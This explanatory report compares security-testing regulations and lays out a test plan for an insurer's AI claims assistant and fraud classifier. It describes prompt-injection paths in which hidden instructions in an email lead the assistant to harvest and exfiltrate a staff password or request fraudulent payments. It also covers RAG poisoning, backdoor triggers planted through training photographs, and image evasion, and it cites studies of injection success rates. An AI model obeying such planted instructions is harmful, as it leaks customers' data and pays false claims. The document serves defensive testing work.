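The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for a technical specification (TS 104 223) and later a European standard (EN 304 223). The code includes data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Under the code, developers should check that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct the model or its training data. They should also have their systems tested before release by independent testers with skills relevant to AI.

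Of the texts compared here, the UK code best covers what general frameworks miss, because it names attacks on AI and calls for independent security testing. But it doesn't specify which techniques testers should try or how often, so two companies could run very different tests and both follow the code.

In the United States, NIST proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. The proposal has separate overlays for users of generative AI, users of predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The insurer would need at least two, for the claims assistant and the classifier. The general catalogue includes penetration testing, so an overlay would be a natural place to require that a test include attacks on the model.

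### The texts compared

| Text | Date and status | Catalogue named | AI attacks named | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 | 2008; guidance | None | None | Test plan and report |
| PCI DSS 11.4 | Version 4.0.1, 2024; binding by contract | None required | None | Results of yearly internal and external tests, with retests after fixes |
| FedRAMP guidance | Version 3.0, 2022; draft successor from 2024 | ATT&CK | None among the six mandatory vectors | Assessor's report, with reasons for exclusions |
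| DORA rules on threat-led tests (European Commission) | 2025; law | None | None | Red-team report, defenders' report and repair plan, then an attestation from the authority |
| TIBER-EU guidance (ECB) | January 2025; optional route to meeting DORA | ATT&CK | None | The same, with scenarios described in line with ATT&CK |
| CBEST guide (Bank of England) | 2024; applies when regulators request or agree to a test | ATT&CK and Cyber Kill Chain, as examples | None in its advice on scenarios | Reports by accredited providers and a repair plan |
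| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law since 2024; duties first due in August 2026, with a postponement proposed | None | Poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality | Technical documentation, including test reports |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | July 2025; voluntary | None required | Theft of the model, jailbreaks, hostile fine-tuning | Developer's own security and safety documentation, with some outside review |
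| UK AI security code and ETSI standard | From January 2025; voluntary | None required | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, reconstruction of the model or data | Security tests by independent testers with AI skills |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Proposed August 2025 | None required | Depends on the overlay | Assessment of the controls |

The first six texts concern whether an intruder could get into an organisation and whether anyone would notice. The others mostly concern how well an AI system or its developer withstands attack. A red team could steal a claims handler's password, reach the insurer's payment service and report every step in ATT&CK terms. That would test the claims function as DORA requires, even if the team never sent the AI claims assistant an email to test how it responds.

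Regulators have a fair reason for leaving specific attacks out of their rules, because attacks change faster than laws. FedRAMP's list of tactics shows how quickly a copied catalogue goes out of date. DORA's wording already permits a test of the claims assistant, because the scenarios must target each critical function in scope, but it also lets testers leave the assistant out. A change in guidance would be enough to fix this. For example, the ECB could ask for ATLAS alongside ATT&CK whenever a function in scope relies on an AI model.

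### Who is qualified to test an AI system

The rules on testers are detailed but concern conventional skills. For a DORA test, the external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The testing company must supply five references from earlier tests. The regulation lists reconnaissance, exploit development, physical penetration and social engineering among the team's skills but does not mention machine learning.

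For CBEST, the Bank of England accredits companies, which must belong to CREST, a membership body for security firms, and employ people with CREST certificates. The Certified Simulated Attack Manager certificate shows competence in penetration testing, project management and managing the risk to live systems. The Certified Simulated Attack Specialist certificate is for people with long experience of simulated attacks. Both certificates are good reasons to trust someone with a live payment service, but they don't show that the holder has ever attacked a language model or computed an altered image.

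The UK's CHECK scheme has traditionally qualified its team leaders in infrastructure or web applications. Someone with either qualification could competently test the servers, accounts and payment service around the claims assistant. The UK code calls for testers with AI skills, but there is no accompanying certificate to prove those skills.

The insurer can write the missing requirement into its contract. The ECB's guidance says the red team's skills should match the scope, such as Linux experience for a firm that mostly uses Linux. By the same reasoning, a test that includes the claims assistant needs someone who has tested language-model applications. The insurer could ask for that experience in at least one of the five references, and for a redacted report showing how the testers measured success. It should ask separately about experience with image classifiers, because people who are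 good at writing prompt injections may know little about evading them.

### What binds the insurer

If the insurer is an EU company that sells car and home insurance, DORA applies to it unless it is small enough for one of the law's exemptions. At least once a year, it must carry out appropriate tests on every IT system that supports a critical or important function. Paying claims is very likely such a function, and the claims assistant supports it. DORA lists penetration testing among many acceptable kinds of test, so this duty doesn't in itself require a penetration test.

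Only larger insurers have to undergo threat-led tests. Under the regulation, an insurer must have more than €1.5 billion in gross written premiums and more than €10 billion in technical provisions, the money it holds against future claims. It must also exceed €3 billion in premiums, €30 billion in provisions, or a tenth of the insurance sector's assets in its country. A further condition concerns the assets of life and mixed insurers, but the wording is unclear about how it applies to a company that sells only car and home cover. The authority can excuse an insurer whose risk or importance doesn't justify a test.

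If the insurer has to undergo one, its scope document must list its critical functions and give a reason for each one it leaves out. For every system in scope, the document must also state whether an outside company runs it and, if so, name that company. The model provider should therefore appear in the document, so the insurer and the authority can ask early whether the test will include attacks on the model.

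Article 15 of the AI Act probably doesn't bind the insurer. Among insurance uses, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not car or home claims. The fraud classifier doesn't appear to fall under any other high-risk use either. Article 15 would apply if the insurer began using its models to price health cover for individuals. Until then, the insurer can voluntarily adopt Article 15's list, which suits the classifier well.

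The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also applies because the claims assistant handles customers' records. It requires security appropriate to the risk and a process for regularly testing that security. An insurer that had never tested whether someone could use an email to make the assistant disclose another customer's file would struggle to defend its testing process after a leak.

FedRAMP doesn't bind the insurer, but a model provider that sells to US agencies may have a FedRAMP assessment, which the insurer could ask about as evidence on the provider's hosting. PCI DSS applies if the insurer takes premiums by card. If it pays claims by bank transfer and keeps the claims assistant away from card data, the assistant will probably be outside the scope of the PCI DSS penetration test.

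A UK subsidiary would face more direct questions about the assistant. In guidance of 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms to show that they understand their AI systems, "the degree of autonomy those systems have" and the controls they need. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms remain responsible when they rely on an outside provider, and that the FCA can fine those that break existing rules. The guidance doesn't prescribe a penetration test, but if a subsidiary let an agent pay claims without human approval, it would find it hard to show that its controls work unless someone had tried to make the agent pay a false claim.

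Most other recent UK work is about criminals who use AI. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to reduce the attack surface that a frontier model could reach. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 resilience exercise will include threats from advanced AI. The exercise will examine how firms respond to serious cyber incidents, and is not a penetration test. Even an insurer with no AI systems would have to prepare for it.

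The regulators are also consulting on broader cyber guidance. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that it would apply to insurers and cover assurance, but add no new rules. It would use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework as a benchmark. It wouldn't apply to UK branches of overseas firms, so the insurer's choice between a branch and a subsidiary affects whether it is covered. The consultation closes on 26 February 2027, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*, and the regulators have published separate material on AI risks that is not open for consultation.

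A single test based only on ATT&CK could therefore satisfy the rules that require the insurer to commission a penetration test, if it met each scheme's conditions on testers, scope and duration. It would be weak evidence of compliance with the broader GDPR and FCA requirements if it left out the assistant, and it would not meet the UK code or cover the attacks in Article 15. The ECB lets testers write the plan and report in any format that contains the required information, so they can list ATLAS techniques next to the ATT&CK ones and test both in the same scenarios, without a second exercise.

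## Writing the test plan

The main rules on penetration testing leave the insurer free to include its AI models but don't explain how, so the insurer and its testers have to work that out themselves. They can write the plan in eight steps:

1. List every AI component and what it can read and do.
2. Name the outcomes the insurer fears.
3. Draw the trust boundaries.
4. List candidate techniques from ATLAS and ATT&CK.
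5. Decide which candidates to test, review or leave out.
6. Agree on access, environment and limits.
7. Fix the success criteria.
8. Record the versions of the catalogues and of the system.

Testers who start with the catalogues have no good basis for leaving anything out, because they don't yet know what the system can do or what the insurer could lose.

### Components, outcomes and boundaries

The quickest way to list the components is to ask the developers for their architecture diagram. Following a few real claims through the system takes a day or so longer, but it is worthwhile for a system that can pay out money because it can reveal components missing from the diagram. For example, the insurer might find a text-recognition tool that reads scanned repair invoices and copies the words into the case notes. An attacker could use that tool to send the language model instructions inside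 an image, a route that MITRE includes under Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093).

The list should also show who runs and who trained each model. Schellman, a firm that sells penetration tests, explains why in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024). A company that uses an established provider's model can leave the security of the provider's network to the provider, but it still has to protect its access keys, control how its application handles the model's output, and watch for a large bill. A company that trained its own model needs testers to examine the training data, possible leaks of that data, and attacks on the model's particular weaknesses. The plan should therefore cover keys, output and spending for the claims assistant, and training data for the fraud classifier.

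Schellman suggests finding the feared outcomes by asking what the worst result of an attack would be. It makes sense to ask the claims managers first, because they know what would hurt the insurer, while testers know what is technically possible. Without the managers' input, a tester might spend days extracting a system prompt whose leak would cost the insurer almost nothing. The managers should also set a limit for each outcome, for example that no money may go to an account that doesn't belong to the policyholder.

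A simple diagram of the claims system has five trust boundaries. OWASP advises testers to list every outside input, including retrieved documents and tool results. For the insurer, this list adds a sixth boundary, between the case notes that the application saves after one email and the prompt it builds for the next. More detail takes more time, and a boundary is worth drawing only where the people or components on one side have less authority than those on the other.

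OWASP also wants testers to set a minimum coverage in advance and report anything untested as a finding. The insurer could require at least one tested or reviewed technique at every boundary an outsider can reach.

### Choosing techniques

Testers can choose candidates by the system's architecture, by the feared outcomes, or by the evidence that attackers use each technique.

Choosing techniques by architecture is fast, and two testers would mostly agree on the result. They can use the ATLAS platform labels to find techniques for predictive, generative and agentic AI, then remove those that need a feature the system lacks. The claims assistant doesn't browse the web, so AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) can't apply, and it has no tool for deleting data, which rules out AML.T0101. But the remaining list is long and unordered.

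Choosing techniques by outcome means working backwards from the loss. For the insurer to pay a false claim, the payment service has to accept a request. That request can come from the model, from someone with a staff login, or from someone with the application's own access key. The model might make the request because of an email, a policy document or a case note. Each route leads to one or more techniques, so every technique in the plan is there because it could lead to the loss.

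Working backwards finds only routes to outcomes that somebody has thought of. The insurer's managers didn't name a huge bill from the model provider, but ATLAS has an entry for it, Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034). Testers should read the remaining ATLAS entries after working backwards. They would also notice that MITRE's definition of Evade AI Model includes wholly synthetic images. Testers who had thought only of altered photographs would miss that a claimant could generate a picture of a dented door that never existed.

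The maturity labels are useful for deciding what to try first, but they are a bad way to decide what to leave out. The insurer's final list has 40 candidates, and in July 2026 MITRE labelled 17 of them Realized. If the testers kept only those 17, just two of the 14 techniques they had planned to try on the claims assistant would remain: direct prompt injection and sending data out through the assistant's tools. They would drop emailed instructions, payments through the assistant's tool, false case notes and planted policy documents. The list would still include six of the nine techniques that the testers can't properly carry out in two weeks, such as training data poisoning.

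Checking the list against version 20 of ATT&CK would bring back indirect prompt injection, but not the payment tool or the false case notes.

Copying the whole ATLAS matrix into the plan leaves too little time for each technique. ATLAS has more than 160 techniques and sub-techniques. Two testers with ten working days each have about 160 hours, so they would have less than an hour to test and write up each entry. Many entries also describe an attacker's preparations, which reveal nothing about the insurer. For example, Consumer Hardware (AML.T0008.001) describes an attacker acquiring a computer, so testers could mark it as covered without testing anything.

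The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, so it recommends ATLAS for threat modelling. A team that copies the ATLAS matrix into its test plan has the vocabulary but is still doing a checkbox exercise.

The best combination is to use architecture to remove techniques, outcomes to select them, and maturity to decide which to try first.

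### One attack path through both catalogues

An attacker can combine techniques from different catalogues. In the path below, an outsider uses the claims assistant to get a staff password and then continues with ordinary intrusion techniques.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions arrives in the claims inbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | No exact entry; Phishing (T1566) is the closest |
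| The model follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) |
| The assistant searches the document store for passwords | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
| The assistant's reply takes a staff password to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration through AI agents |
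| The attacker logs in as a claims handler | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| The attacker copies customers' files | Data from Information Repositories (AML.T0036) | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) |

If the insurer hired one team for the AI system and another for the network, the AI team might stop after the fourth step and report a leaked password. The network team might start with a password and report that a claims handler can read many files. Each finding could look moderate on its own, but together they mean that anyone with an email address can read customers' files.

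If the model ignores every test email, the testers may never reach the later steps of the planned path, and the insurer would then learn nothing about its document store or staff accounts. The plan should therefore include a separate starting point for each step. The testers could send search requests straight to the document tool, and the insurer could give them a dummy staff login for the fifth step. The testers would record which steps they reached by attack and which with the insurer's help.

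Attackers can also use network access to attack the assistant. For example, someone with a stolen staff password (T1078) could change a policy document (RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070) so that the assistant pays claims it should refuse (AML.T0053). A network tester who finds a login with permission to edit policy documents should give it to whoever is testing the assistant.

### The insurer's applicability table

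Each candidate now needs one of three decisions. "Tested" means the testers will attack the system as it runs in normal use, live or in a faithful copy. "Assessed by review" means somebody will examine records, experiment on a deliberately changed copy, or obtain evidence from a supplier. "Excluded" means an attacker might succeed with the technique but the insurer has chosen to leave it out. Techniques that can't apply, such as web clickbait, go in an appendix and don't count towards the 40.

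A technique that appears in both catalogues counts once. The list includes an ATT&CK technique only if an attacker could use it to reach the AI systems or the payment service. The insurer would plan its general network test separately.

| Decision | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Tested on the claims assistant (14) | Direct, indirect and triggered prompt injection (AML.T0051.000, .001, .002); Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093); LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068); Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094); AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086); AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080); RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070); discovery of the system prompt (AML.T0069.002) and of tool definitions (AML.T0084.001); AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098); LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |
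| Tested on the fraud classifier (6) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015); Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003); Black-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.001); Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002); Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041); Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) |
| Tested on accounts and servers (6) | Valid Accounts (T1078); Unsecured Credentials (T1552); Phishing (T1566); Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190); Data from Information Repositories (T1213); Application Access Token (T1550.001) |
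| Assessed by review (9) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020); Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004); AI Supply Chain Compromise of software, data and models (AML.T0010.001, .002, .003); Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002); Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002); Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001); Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) |
| Excluded (5) | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029); White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000); LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054); LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061); Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) |

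In the plan itself, every technique has its own row with a reason and a method. Six of the rows might read as follows.

| Technique | Feared outcome | Decision and reason | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001, T1698) | Wrongful payment, data leak | Tested. Anyone can email the claims inbox | Emails from invented claimants, sent through the normal inbox with filters on |
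| Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003) | Fraudulent photograph accepted | Tested. It needs only ordinary photo-editing software | Staged damage photographs, each sent in an edited and an unedited version |
| Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055, T1552) | Wrongful payment, data leak | Tested. With a working password, an attacker doesn't need the model | Search of documents, logs and settings for passwords and keys |
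| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Fraudulent photograph accepted | Assessed by review. The next retraining comes after the test ends, and damage could last | Data provenance review, harmless marked photographs, and a retrained copy |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003; closest in ATT&CK, T1195) | All three | Assessed by review. The insurer can't authorise an attack on a supplier | Evidence from the provider; check of any model file downloaded to build the classifier |
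| Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029, T1499) | None of the three | Excluded. A flood of requests could slow the service for the provider's other customers | None. The head of claims accepts the gap for one year |

The other exclusions need reasons too. White-Box Optimization requires the classifier's parameters, which a claimant doesn't have. The insurer should reverse this decision if the testers steal the model file. Jailbreaks are mostly used to obtain forbidden content, which isn't one of the feared outcomes, though the testers may still borrow jailbreak wording for their injections. Self-replicating prompts are excluded because one could escape in a reply and reach somebody else's AI assistant. Chaff, in this case a flood of suspicious photographs, is excluded because it would overload the claims staff and delay genuine claims. Lack of budget is also an acceptable reason if a named manager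 has signed it.

The testers plan to try 26 of the 40 candidates, or 65%. This figure measures the scope of the plan and would be the same whether the attacks all succeeded or all failed. It also depends on how the testers count. If they listed the three kinds of prompt injection as one technique and the three ways of altering a photograph as another, the figure would fall to 22 of 36 (61%) for the same work. Adding ten routine network techniques would raise it to 36 of 50 (72%) without making the testers more likely to discover that the assistant pays strangers. The figure also gives discovering the tool definitions the same weight as indirect prompt injection, which could lead directly to a loss.

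The insurer can use the table to see what the testers will leave out and to object before work starts.

### Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

If the insurer retrains the classifier only every few months, the testers can't poison its training data and see the result within two weeks. They also have no right to break into the model provider's systems. The insurer has three substitutes for these tests, each of which provides different information.

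A provenance review checks whether a poisoner could get data into the training set. The reviewers pick a batch of training photographs and trace who sent them, who labelled them, who could have changed the labels and whether anyone checked. If the insurer pays an outside company for labelling, that company is part of the route, as MITRE notes in its entry on compromised data. The testers can try part of the route safely by submitting test claims with harmless, marked photographs. If these turn up in the next training set with the label "genuine", a fraudster's photographs could get in the same way. The insurer then removes the test photographs before retraining.

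Reviews like this can depend heavily on the reviewer. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes a more repeatable method. The reviewer scores each security control from 0 to 3 after inspecting a specified record, such as a build log or a list of software components. A program then combines the scores to rate how feasible each attack technique is, using the links between techniques and defences in a fixed version of ATLAS.

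Huang and colleagues applied the method to five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results with one group of controls set to the top score. Their risk index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a system for running models, and from 324 to 266 for another project, while the worst single risk stayed the same. The researchers raised the control scores by hand and had designed the program so that better controls never increase feasibility, so these falls aren't evidence that attacks became harder. The insurer could still use the scoring method so that next year's reviewers can repeat this year's review and compare the results.

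To estimate how much poisoned data an attack would need, the testers retrain a copy of the classifier with doctored photographs that are labelled as genuine and all contain the same small sticker. They count how many they need before the copy accepts any photograph with that sticker. Suppose the answer is 200. A claimant who gets 15 photographs a year into the training set would need more than 13 years, but a ring of 20 such claimants would need only eight months. The insurer could then decide whether to limit how many training photographs it takes from any one customer or repair shop.

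An easier check is to run the classifier on a fixed set of known photographs after every retraining. OWASP recommends this kind of validation for detecting poisoned models. The check would catch a general loss of accuracy, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because none of the known photographs would contain the attacker's sticker.

The insurer depends mostly on the provider for evidence about the language model. It should ask which model version the provider's security tests covered, who carried them out, which techniques they tried, whether the provider trains on the insurer's data, and how soon it would report a break-in. Good answers would reduce the concern about a compromised supplier, but they wouldn't show how the model behaves with the insurer's prompt and payment tool.

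The insurer can inspect more of the classifier's supply chain itself. If the developers started from a downloaded model, the testers can check the file against the publisher's checksum (a short string that changes if the file does) and scan it for malicious code. These checks matter because, as MITRE points out, loading a model often runs code saved in the file.

### Access and environment

The testers could start with no inside knowledge, some, or all of it. A test without inside knowledge resembles an outsider's first attempt, but the testers may spend most of their two weeks learning what a patient attacker could discover over several months. For the claims assistant, the insurer should give them the list of tools and the system prompt, which attackers can often extract anyway.

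For the classifier, OWASP recommends that testers start with the model's parameters only if a relevant attacker could have them. Otherwise, they use queries, a substitute model or common-sense edits. In OWASP's example, a model estimates a horse's age from a picture. After attempts to fool the model by querying it fail, the tester trains a substitute on a database of horse pictures and uses it to prepare altered images. Some of these also fool the original model, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the model fails the test. The insurer's testers could do the same with public photographs of damaged cars.

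They also need to know when to stop, and OWASP suggests continuing for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. A fraudster is unlikely to spend weeks training a model for a single €500 claim, but an organised group might if it could reuse the method on hundreds of claims. The insurer could therefore reasonably allow three days of a machine-learning specialist's time.

The insurer next chooses whether to test the live system or a copy. In the live system, the testers face the real filters and staff, but a mistake can affect real customers. A copy is safer and allows thousands of attempts, but it's useful only if it has the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live system. The insurer should use a copy for most attempts and then repeat the most successful ones in the live system, under close supervision.

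In both environments, test inputs should take the same route as a customer's. If the application shrinks every photograph before passing it to the classifier, that may remove a faint pattern, and a tester who fed images directly to the model would overstate the risk. Before attacking, the testers should also send ordinary claims to check that the controls work normally. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control was already broken.

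### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are the limits the owner and the testers agree on in advance. A conventional test already needs dates, emergency contacts and a list of forbidden targets. Testing AI adds several problems.

The insurer needs the provider's written permission, because the provider's terms may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. The permission should name the account, the dates and the kinds of attack. Providers also close accounts that look malicious. If the testers shared an account with the live assistant, an automatic suspension could stop the insurer from handling real claims. The testers should therefore use a separate account, and the insurer should check that its settings match those of the live one.

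The testers also need a spending limit. If each email costs five cents to process, 3,000 test emails cost €150. But one of MITRE's examples of a resource-wasting prompt is an instruction to summarise the same text a thousand times. If the assistant followed it and each summary cost five cents, that email would cost €50. A hard cap on the test account is safer than an alert, which might go unread over a weekend.

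A planted sentence may remain in the case notes or the document store after the test, and a doctored photograph may end up in the next training set. The testers should give every test claim and document a unique marker, and the insurer should save a copy of the notes and the document index before the test. Deleting the original document may not be enough, because the search index or a cache can still hold the text. OWASP recommends checking for such leftover text as part of the test. Afterwards, the testers should search for every marker and confirm that nothing remains.

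The test plan should also protect other people's data and service. The testers should use invented customers and try to make the assistant reveal one's record to another. If a real record appears, they should stop, save only what they need to prove the leak, and tell the insurer's data protection officer. Outgoing emails should go only to addresses the testers control. Limiting the request rate protects other companies that share the provider's service.

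To test payments safely, the insurer could block each transfer just before it reaches the bank, but this leaves any later checks untested. Schellman encourages testers to show the full impact of a finding within the agreed scope. As a compromise, the insurer could block nearly all transfers but allow one or two payments of €1 to an account it owns, while the finance department watches. The amount and the account should be the only differences from a real attack.

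The claims staff are also part of the system. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording or a long series of approval requests makes people careless. Such a test is realistic, since larger claims and flagged photographs go to the staff, but it means deceiving them. The insurer should decide beforehand who must consent and should promise not to use the results against individuals.

### Success criteria and versions

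The testers could judge an attack by what the assistant writes or by what it does. Text is easy to search automatically, but the assistant may write "I have paid your claim" without requesting a payment, or request one and not mention it. OWASP considers it more effective in such cases to check the later effects. For a wrongful payment, the plan should set separate criteria for the model's request, the payment service's acceptance and the transfer itself.

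The insurer also has to decide what counts as a failed test. OWASP weighs the harm against how likely the attack is, and allows for an alert that lets someone respond in time. If the insurer relies on an alert to stop a payment, the plan has to specify who receives it and how quickly they must act. OWASP also warns against dismissing a serious result just because it is rare. The plan should set the number of attempts in advance, since that determines how rare a success the testers can detect.

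The plan should also include genuine claims and set a limit on how many the system may wrongly refuse, because an assistant that refused every claim would resist every attempt to obtain a false payment. Srivastava and colleagues note that most testing is in English, so the testers should write both the genuine claims and the attacks in the languages that customers use.

Finally, the testers record the versions of ATT&CK and ATLAS they used. For ATT&CK they record the full number, because even a minor release can change the wording of an entry. Version 20.1 has already followed 20.0, although MITRE's *Version History* explains that such releases mostly correct typing and data errors. MITRE keeps old versions of ATT&CK online, so readers can look up the definitions the testers used. ATLAS changes monthly, so the testers should save its data file with the plan. The insurer can either freeze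 the catalogues when it signs the contract or add new entries as they appear. Freezing makes the work predictable but leaves out later entries, a disadvantage that a single check just before testing starts mostly removes.

The record should include the provider's exact model identifier, since a general name may point to a different model next week. It should also include the system prompt, the tools' permissions, the date of the document index, and the date the classifier was last trained. If the provider changes the model during the test, the testers should note the time and repeat a sample of earlier attempts, because the results before and after the change come from two different systems.

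## Running the tests and measuring the results

The testers have to repeat each attack on the claims assistant and measure how often it succeeds. The insurer learns almost nothing from one planted email that fails to produce a payment, because the same email might work on the next run. The fraud classifier needs different measurements, since it normally gives the same photograph the same answer every time.

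### Why one failure proves little

Most conventional flaws are either present or absent. If a server lacks a patch, a working exploit will succeed every time. Some flaws are exceptions, such as those that appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, but a tester can usually try an exploit once or twice and move on.

NVISO compares two pieces of code. The first calculates a discount, and a tester can check that the answer for 100 is always 10. The second prompts a model to summarise meeting notes, which has many correct answers. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the claims assistant might ignore a planted instruction 60 times and follow it on the 61st. Testers can make a test easier to repeat by using fixed settings that reduce the randomness, but they would be measuring a different system unless the live assistant uses the same settings.

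*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) observes that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour. A fraudster whose first email fails can also read the reply and write a better email.

The table shows how little a run of failures rules out. The second column gives the success rate at which a run of failures that long would still happen 5% of the time, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

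| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

For 30 or more attempts, three divided by the number of attempts roughly matches the second column. Test emails take little time or money to send, so neither is a good reason to stop at 30.

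### Running the trials

A trial begins when a test email enters the claims inbox and ends when the assistant finishes processing it. OWASP suggests pairing each attack with its own automatic detector. In one of its examples, a support ticket contains a hidden text request for a database password, and the detector checks whether the system uses its password tool and then sends anything outside. The insurer's detector for wrongful payments would search the payment service's records for the test claim's marker, and its detector for leaks would search outgoing emails for an invented customer's details.

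*Prompt injection at scale*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why the choice of detector matters. In its basic test, a model counts as compromised if it repeats a code word planted in a tool's output. This shows that planted text can sway the model, but not that anyone would lose money. In a second test, which is closer to the insurer's problem, 12 of 16 leading models requested a fraudulent refund when the planted instruction added to the user's task. This count doesn't show how often any one model would do so.

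The largest public competition on indirect prompt injection also judged attacks mainly by their effects. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. In 39 of them, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to hide what it had done. The insurer could record concealment separately, because a claims handler who notices a strange reply might still stop the payment.

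Next, the testers need a variety of payloads, which are the texts that an attacker plants. A payload family is a set of payloads built on the same idea, such as imitating the system prompt or pleading that the claimant is in hospital. If the testers prepare 20 families, write ten payloads for each and send every payload three times, they will run 30 trials per family and 600 in all.

They could reach 600 more easily by rewording one email, but a larger collection of attacks isn't always more useful, as an experiment in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) shows. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained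 on PISmith's attacks failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 11.

Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen ones that simple attacks could already break, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept reusing a few tricks. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that RL-Hammer could pass its own variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. If a supplier tells the insurer that its product survived thousands of attacks, the insurer should ask how many families of attack they came from.

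Changing one thing at a time within a family helps testers tell whether the wording, the hiding place or the requested action made the difference. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, recommends an adaptive method of this kind, based on a study of 14 models.

Testers should also run some families over several emails, since a claimant can reply to the assistant. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and with whole conversations. Single prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, while conversations succeeded 24.7% and 16.2% of the time. Three Amazon models were more vulnerable to single prompts than to conversations, so testers can't predict one result from the other. Cisco tested the models without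 a business application around them, so these rates don't carry over to the claims assistant.

The testers log every trial, including the failures. Each entry records the exact email, its family, the time, the model version, what the assistant did and how far the attack got. It also lists the identifier of every technique the attempt reached. If the spam filter stops an email, the trial counts as an attempt at delivery (AML.T0093) but not at injection (AML.T0051.001).

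### Nine successes in 600 trials

Suppose the payment service accepts a transfer to a stranger's account in nine of the 600 trials. The attack success rate is 9/600, or 1.5%. A second series of 600 would probably give a slightly different rate, so the testers calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

The usual choice for rare events is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95%, its ends are:

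(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 600, this gives about 0.8% to 2.8%. The simpler plus-or-minus formula taught in most introductory courses is inaccurate with so few successes and can produce a negative lower bound.

The Wilson formula assumes 600 independent trials, but thirty emails built on one idea tend to succeed or fail together. If the nine successes came from nine different families, the interval would be about right. If all nine came from one family, the testers would have found one idea that worked 30% of the time and 19 that never worked.

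Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per family and *ρ* is the correlation between trials in the same family. With all nine successes in one family, *ρ* is about 0.28 and the divisor is about 9. The 600 trials are worth about 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.3% to 8%. Even this interval is approximate, because only one family had any successes. The calculation also assumes the 20 families are a random sample of what attackers might try, but the testers chose them.

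Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) made such an adjustment in *Adaptive Adversaries*, where they replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each against the same models. The sequences worked again in 125 of 186 trials, or 67%. The plain Wilson formula would give an interval of about 60% to 74%, but allowing for the repeats widened it to 58% to 76%. Since a known attack can fail a third of the time, if the insurer fixes a flaw and then resends the successful email once, a failure is poor evidence that the fix worked.

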